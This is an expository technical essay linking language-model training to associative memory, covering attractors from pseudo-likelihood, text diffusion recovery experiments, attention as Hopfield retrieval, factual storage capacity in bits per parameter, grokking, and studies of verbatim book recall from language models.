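A word can't be changed slightly, as a pixel can be made slightly brighter, so diffusion models for text add noise by replacing some of the words with random ones. The network learns to predict the originals. Most chatbots instead learn a simpler task, predicting the next word from the words before it. In both cases, training raises the probability that the network gives to the correct word in its context. This objective can create attractors without an energy function.

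### Attractors from prediction

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The simplest case has only two possible tokens, 1 and −1, and a linear predictor that guesses each token in a text from all the others. The total input to position i is h_i = Σ_j J_ij x_j, where the sum leaves out position i itself. The predictor gives the correct token x_i the probability

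p_i = 1/(1 + e^(−2m_i)), where m_i = x_i h_i

The number m_i is the margin at position i. (Unlike the margins in the section on capacity, it grows if all the weights grow.) Training minimises −log p_i, summed over all positions and training texts. Taking the derivative with respect to J_ij shows that each text changes this connection by an amount proportional to

x_i x_j × (1 − tanh m_i)

The product x_i x_j is the Hebbian term, which stores the text. The bracket is a penalty for a small margin, and it falls from 1 at a margin of 0 to 0.24 at a margin of 1 and 0.005 at a margin of 3. If the connections start at zero, every margin is 0, so the first step of training is exactly Hopfield's storage formula. After that, texts that the network already predicts confidently add almost nothing to the connections, and training works mostly on the tokens the network is closest to getting wrong.

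A Hebbian network fails early because its margins are uneven, and continued training evens them out. Once every margin is positive, the weights keep growing, while their direction slowly approaches the one that maximises the smallest rescaled margin. Larger margins widen the basins of attraction around the training texts.

The formula also shows why there is no Hopfield energy, which requires J_ij and J_ji to be equal. Both receive the same Hebbian term, but the penalty for J_ij depends on the margin at position i and the penalty for J_ji depends on the margin at position j. They are therefore equal after the first step but differ later.

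In *Pseudo-likelihood produces associative memories able to generalize, even for asymmetric couplings*, D'Amico and colleagues trained such networks on random patterns of 1,000 units. The patterns had large basins even when their number was well above the Hebbian limit of 0.138N. The basins shrank rapidly towards zero once there were more patterns than units, although such a network can in principle store up to 2N patterns. Forcing the connections to be symmetric did not enlarge the basins, and sometimes made them smaller.

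With structured data, the networks also had attractors near examples they had never seen. D'Amico and colleagues started each network at a training or test example, let it settle, and measured how closely the final state matched the example. They used small black-and-white images of handwritten digits. When there were few training images, those images were fixed points. When there were many, networks started at either training or test images settled into states that matched the starting image on about 92% of the pixels. Because no unit has a connection to itself, the network cannot pass this test by copying its input.

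Protein sequences from two families were harder to recall. With enough training data, the networks settled into states that preserved only 55% to 60% of the amino acids in the starting sequence, whether it came from the training or test set. That is more than two natural proteins from the same family share on average, so the attractors carry information about the family but do not reproduce the individual protein. In another test, the data came from a simulated magnet with known connections between its 1,024 units. Given enough examples, the network learned approximately the true connections, so it settled into much the same state as the magnet when both started from the same example.

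These results concern attractors, but they have the same limitation as the simulations of Kalaj and colleagues, because the runs on structured data started exactly at the examples.

### Repairing damaged sentences

*Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (Pham, Zaki and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to text diffusion models. These models use a large vocabulary and a transformer, but they still predict a probability for each token from the noisy text. The derivation above does not cover them, so the evidence is experimental.

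The training data came from LM1B, a benchmark of about a billion words of English, cut into sequences of 128 tokens. The models came in three sizes, from 8 layers and about 24 million parameters to a much wider network with 24 layers. The researchers trained 54 models of each size, 162 in all, on between 0.01% and 100% of the data. They then replaced tokens at random in 5,000 training sequences and 5,000 test sequences, at various levels of corruption, ran the denoising process, and counted how many of the replaced tokens it restored exactly.

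With little data, the models restored training sequences perfectly but failed on test sequences, where they even changed undamaged tokens. As the training set grew, recovery fell for training sequences and rose for test sequences until the two rates were equal. As with images, larger models needed more data to reach this point. The cause of the shift is also as hard to identify as it was for images, because every model trained for up to a million steps regardless of the amount of data. A sequence in the smallest training set therefore appeared 10,000 times as often as one in the full set.

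Pham and colleagues propose using conditional entropy to detect the change from memorisation to generalisation. It measures how widely the network spreads its probability over possible tokens, given the noisy text. The entropy is 0 bits if one token has all the probability and 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely. In a model that has memorised its data, the entropy is near zero both for training sequences and for many of the sequences it generates. With somewhat more data, the entropy distributions of training and generated sequences separate. With the full dataset they overlap again, at values clearly above zero. Overlap alone therefore cannot show that a model generalises, since it also occurs when the model copies its training data. The method is still convenient, because it needs neither a test set nor a second model.

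Recovering an unseen sentence is different from writing a good new one. If four words would fit equally well in a damaged position, a perfect model that samples among them restores the original only a quarter of the time, although all its sentences are good. A model can also recover many tokens by guessing them from the surrounding words, without an attractor at the sentence. Pham and colleagues acknowledge this. They keep the word "basin" because the process ends close to the original sentence and the tokens it fails to restore are usually valid alternatives. In their view, the attractor is flat, and its flat directions correspond to different phrasings of the same sentence. That is plausible, but they leave testing it to later work.

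Recovery also starts near an existing sentence, so it does not show where the model would end up from pure noise. The researchers judged text that the models wrote from scratch by its perplexity, which is how surprising the text is to another language model, here GPT-2 Large. Perplexity was low for models trained on very little data, rose as the data grew, and then fell to a steady level at about the point where the recovery rates met. The low values for models trained on very little data presumably reflect copied sentences, which are good English. Perplexity alone therefore cannot separate copying from good writing, but together with the recovery rates it suggests that the models trained on the most data write reasonable new text.

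### Attention as one step of retrieval

Next-word models add tokens to a text instead of repairing it, and their link to associative memory runs through attention. In an attention layer, each token collects information from other tokens in the text. The layer multiplies the vector that represents each token by three learned matrices, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for a token with query q is

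Σ_i w_i v_i, with w_i proportional to exp(q·k_i/√d)

where the weights sum to 1, d is the number of entries in a key, and the sum runs over the token itself and those before it.

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) showed in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* that attention closely resembles one retrieval step in the log-sum-exp memory from the section on diffusion models, using overlaps instead of distances. That step replaces the state x with an average of the stored patterns ξ^μ, weighted in proportion to exp(β x·ξ^μ). These are the attention weights if the query is the state, the keys are the stored patterns and β is 1/√d.

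The size of β determines whether the result is one pattern or a blend. Suppose the query has dot products of 4, 2 and 1 with three keys. With β = 1, the weights are 84%, 11% and 4%, and the output is close to the first pattern. With β = 1/8, which corresponds to keys of 64 numbers, the weights are 41%, 32% and 28%. A trained network can make up for a small β by learning queries and keys with larger magnitudes. Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention in the early layers of trained transformers mostly averages over all the tokens, while later layers average over subsets.

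A Hopfield network compares its state with stored patterns and returns a mixture of those patterns, whereas attention compares a query with keys and returns a mixture of values. The output of attention need not resemble any key, so it cannot simply serve as the next query. According to *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024), the Hopfield update equals attention when there is a single attention head and the learned matrices are identity matrices. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes self-attention as a limiting case of a more general Hopfield network, but attention still uses separate keys and values.

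An associative memory repeats its update until it settles, while a transformer applies each attention layer once per pass and then moves on to layers with other weights. Ramsauer and colleagues address this difference by proving that one update usually gets very close to the fixed point, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the patterns become better separated. When patterns are similar, the guarantee does not help, and the fixed point is itself an average of them.

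The patterns stored in attention are the tokens of the current text, so they change with every prompt. Comparing attention to an associative memory explains how a model can look something up in its prompt, but recall of the training data has to come from the weights.

### How many facts fit in the weights

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, studied how weights can store facts such as countries and their capitals. Each input x has a random vector e_x of length 1 with d entries, and each possible answer y has a random vector u_y of the same kind. A single matrix stores all the facts as a sum, much as the Hebbian rule does:

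W = Σ_x u_f(x) e_xᵀ

where f(x) is the answer for x. To recall an answer, multiply e_x by W and pick the answer whose vector has the largest dot product with the result. The correct answer scores about 1. Each of the other facts adds an error of about 1/d with a random sign, so N facts add a total error of about √N/d. The method works as long as this is small, which allows N to grow almost in proportion to d², the number of weights. A rough calculation for d = 1,000 gives about 13,000 facts with no mistakes in a matrix of a million weights. If W had to reproduce the answer's vector exactly, as a Hopfield network does, it could store only about d facts. Choosing from a fixed list of answers is much easier.

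Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every question in a factual recall task if the number of weights in either its attention or its MLP (the feedforward network that follows attention) is proportional to the number of facts, up to logarithmic factors. No method can do much better with weights of limited precision, because N facts, each with M equally likely answers, contain N log₂ M bits. The proof shows that suitable weights exist. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) analyses training on a finite sample and shows that it reaches the best possible capacity under certain conditions.

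Nichani and colleagues also analysed training in a simplified model and found an intermediate stage, which they call hallucination, where the model has learned which answers go with a relation but ignores the subject. It would name a random country's capital when asked for the capital of France.

These results all concern stored content. The network returns an answer to a question but does not take that answer back as input, so it has no attractor in the sense that applies to autoencoders.

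In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute that the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the number of facts. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts and searched for the narrowest network that could learn them all. This minimum width grew only logarithmically, from about 3 to 19 as the number of facts increased more than a thousandfold. They attribute the worse results of earlier experiments to short training and limited tuning. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the number of weights outside the embedding table had to grow faster than the number of facts.

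The embedding table holds one learned vector for each entity, and in these experiments the number of entities grew with the number of facts. For 49,920 facts, the table had about 316,000 parameters and the rest of the network had 4,617. With the table included, Basareh and colleagues get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all datasets of 1,560 facts or more, which is linear growth again.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but switched from 9,216 entities with one relation to 96 entities with 96 relations, which made the embedding table much smaller. The required width rose from 6 to 45. By my count, the first network stored 2.2 bits per parameter overall and the second 1.8. The facts seem to move between the table and the rest of the network, while the number of bits stored per parameter stays roughly the same. Their result therefore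 does not contradict Nichani and colleagues, who kept the embeddings fixed and random so that the embeddings could not store anything.

### Bits per parameter and the start of generalisation

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity with random strings, which leave nothing to generalise. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total. A trained model that predicts a string well can compress it, and the number of bits saved is the amount the model has stored. As the training set grew, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters could therefore store about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 strings. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.5 to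 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage.

Other estimates are lower. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier found about 2 bits with invented biographies.

| Source | What the networks stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | About 3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | About 2 |
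| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) | Random strings, in a small set of weights added to a trained model | At least 2.0 |
| Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random answers to short questions | About 0.8 |

Differences in training explain part of the spread in these figures. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. All these figures are lower bounds on capacity, since they measure what a particular training run stored. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the size of models with undisclosed parameter counts from how many facts they recall.

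Morris and colleagues then trained models on deduplicated web text. Error on new text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. One explanation they discuss is that a model that can no longer store each text separately has to store the general patterns that texts share. Overloaded Hopfield networks that store features behave similarly. The experiments measured how well the models compress and predict text, so they do not show whether attractors appeared or vanished.

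Song and Ye found that a model can generalise even when it has enough capacity to memorise all its training data. They trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number, using half of all possible questions for training and the rest for testing. Many models with more than enough capacity to memorise the training questions learned the rule with no delay between success on the training set and success on the test set. Only larger models memorised first and generalised later, a delay known as grokking.

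Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising the data and learning the rule. They measured how long each model took to memorise an equal amount of random data and how long it took to learn the rule. Memorisation time rose steeply with the share of the model's capacity that the data would fill. Their fitted formula gives about 37 passes over the data at a tenth of capacity and about 3,100 at half. Large models memorise so quickly that they finish before they learn the rule. The point where the two times were equal predicted where grokking began, though with a consistent offset. Division has a short exact rule and web text does not, so Morris and colleagues may still be right about language. But the result agrees with the image experiments in which training time mattered as well as capacity.

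### Reciting the training text

Morris and colleagues also tested whether their models could complete training texts word for word from the first 32 tokens. Models trained on very small datasets completed every training text. With large datasets, the completion rate fell until it matched the rate for texts outside the training set. The remaining completions came from ordinary prediction, since some sentences have only one likely ending.

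Large models can still hold long passages. An 8-billion-parameter model storing 3.6 bits per parameter could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly 0.05% of the 7 terabytes of training text that Morris and colleagues report for one such model. That is too little for most of the training data, but far more than a single book would take up. Popular books also probably appear many times in web data, whereas Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from their data.

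*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) showed that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, can reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, more than 300 pages, almost word for word. Because the model had memorised the book so thoroughly, it needed only a short piece of the real text to start, and then continued from its own output. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that four commercial models also produced long, near-verbatim passages of copyrighted books.

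The share of a book that counts as recalled depends on the minimum match length. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where the weights hold the text, from extraction, where the model produces it. The usual standard for extraction is a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, because shorter matches can come from chance, common phrases or the prompt.

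Cooper, who also worked on the Llama study, applies this standard to *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reports that commercial models reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset). The models received detailed plot summaries of short excerpts and generated 100 versions of each excerpt, and the study counted every run of five words that matched anywhere in the book. A book of 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, about 100 times its length, so many five-word matches could arise without any memory of the book. The count excluded phrases that also appeared in the prompt, but the study had no control, such as the same procedure on a book the model could not have seen. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. The objection to the 85–90% figure seems right. Recovery rates for damaged sentences have the same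 problem, because a good predictor will get many words right that it never stored.

Verbatim recall shows that the weights contain a text, which is memorisation in the strict sense, but it doesn't show that the text is an attractor. In the Llama example, the model sometimes departs from the book by a word or two and then returns to it, much as an autoencoder that has stored a loop of images returns to the loop after a small error. A proper test would change words in the prompt, or in the text the model has just written, and measure how much can be changed before the model no longer returns to the original text.
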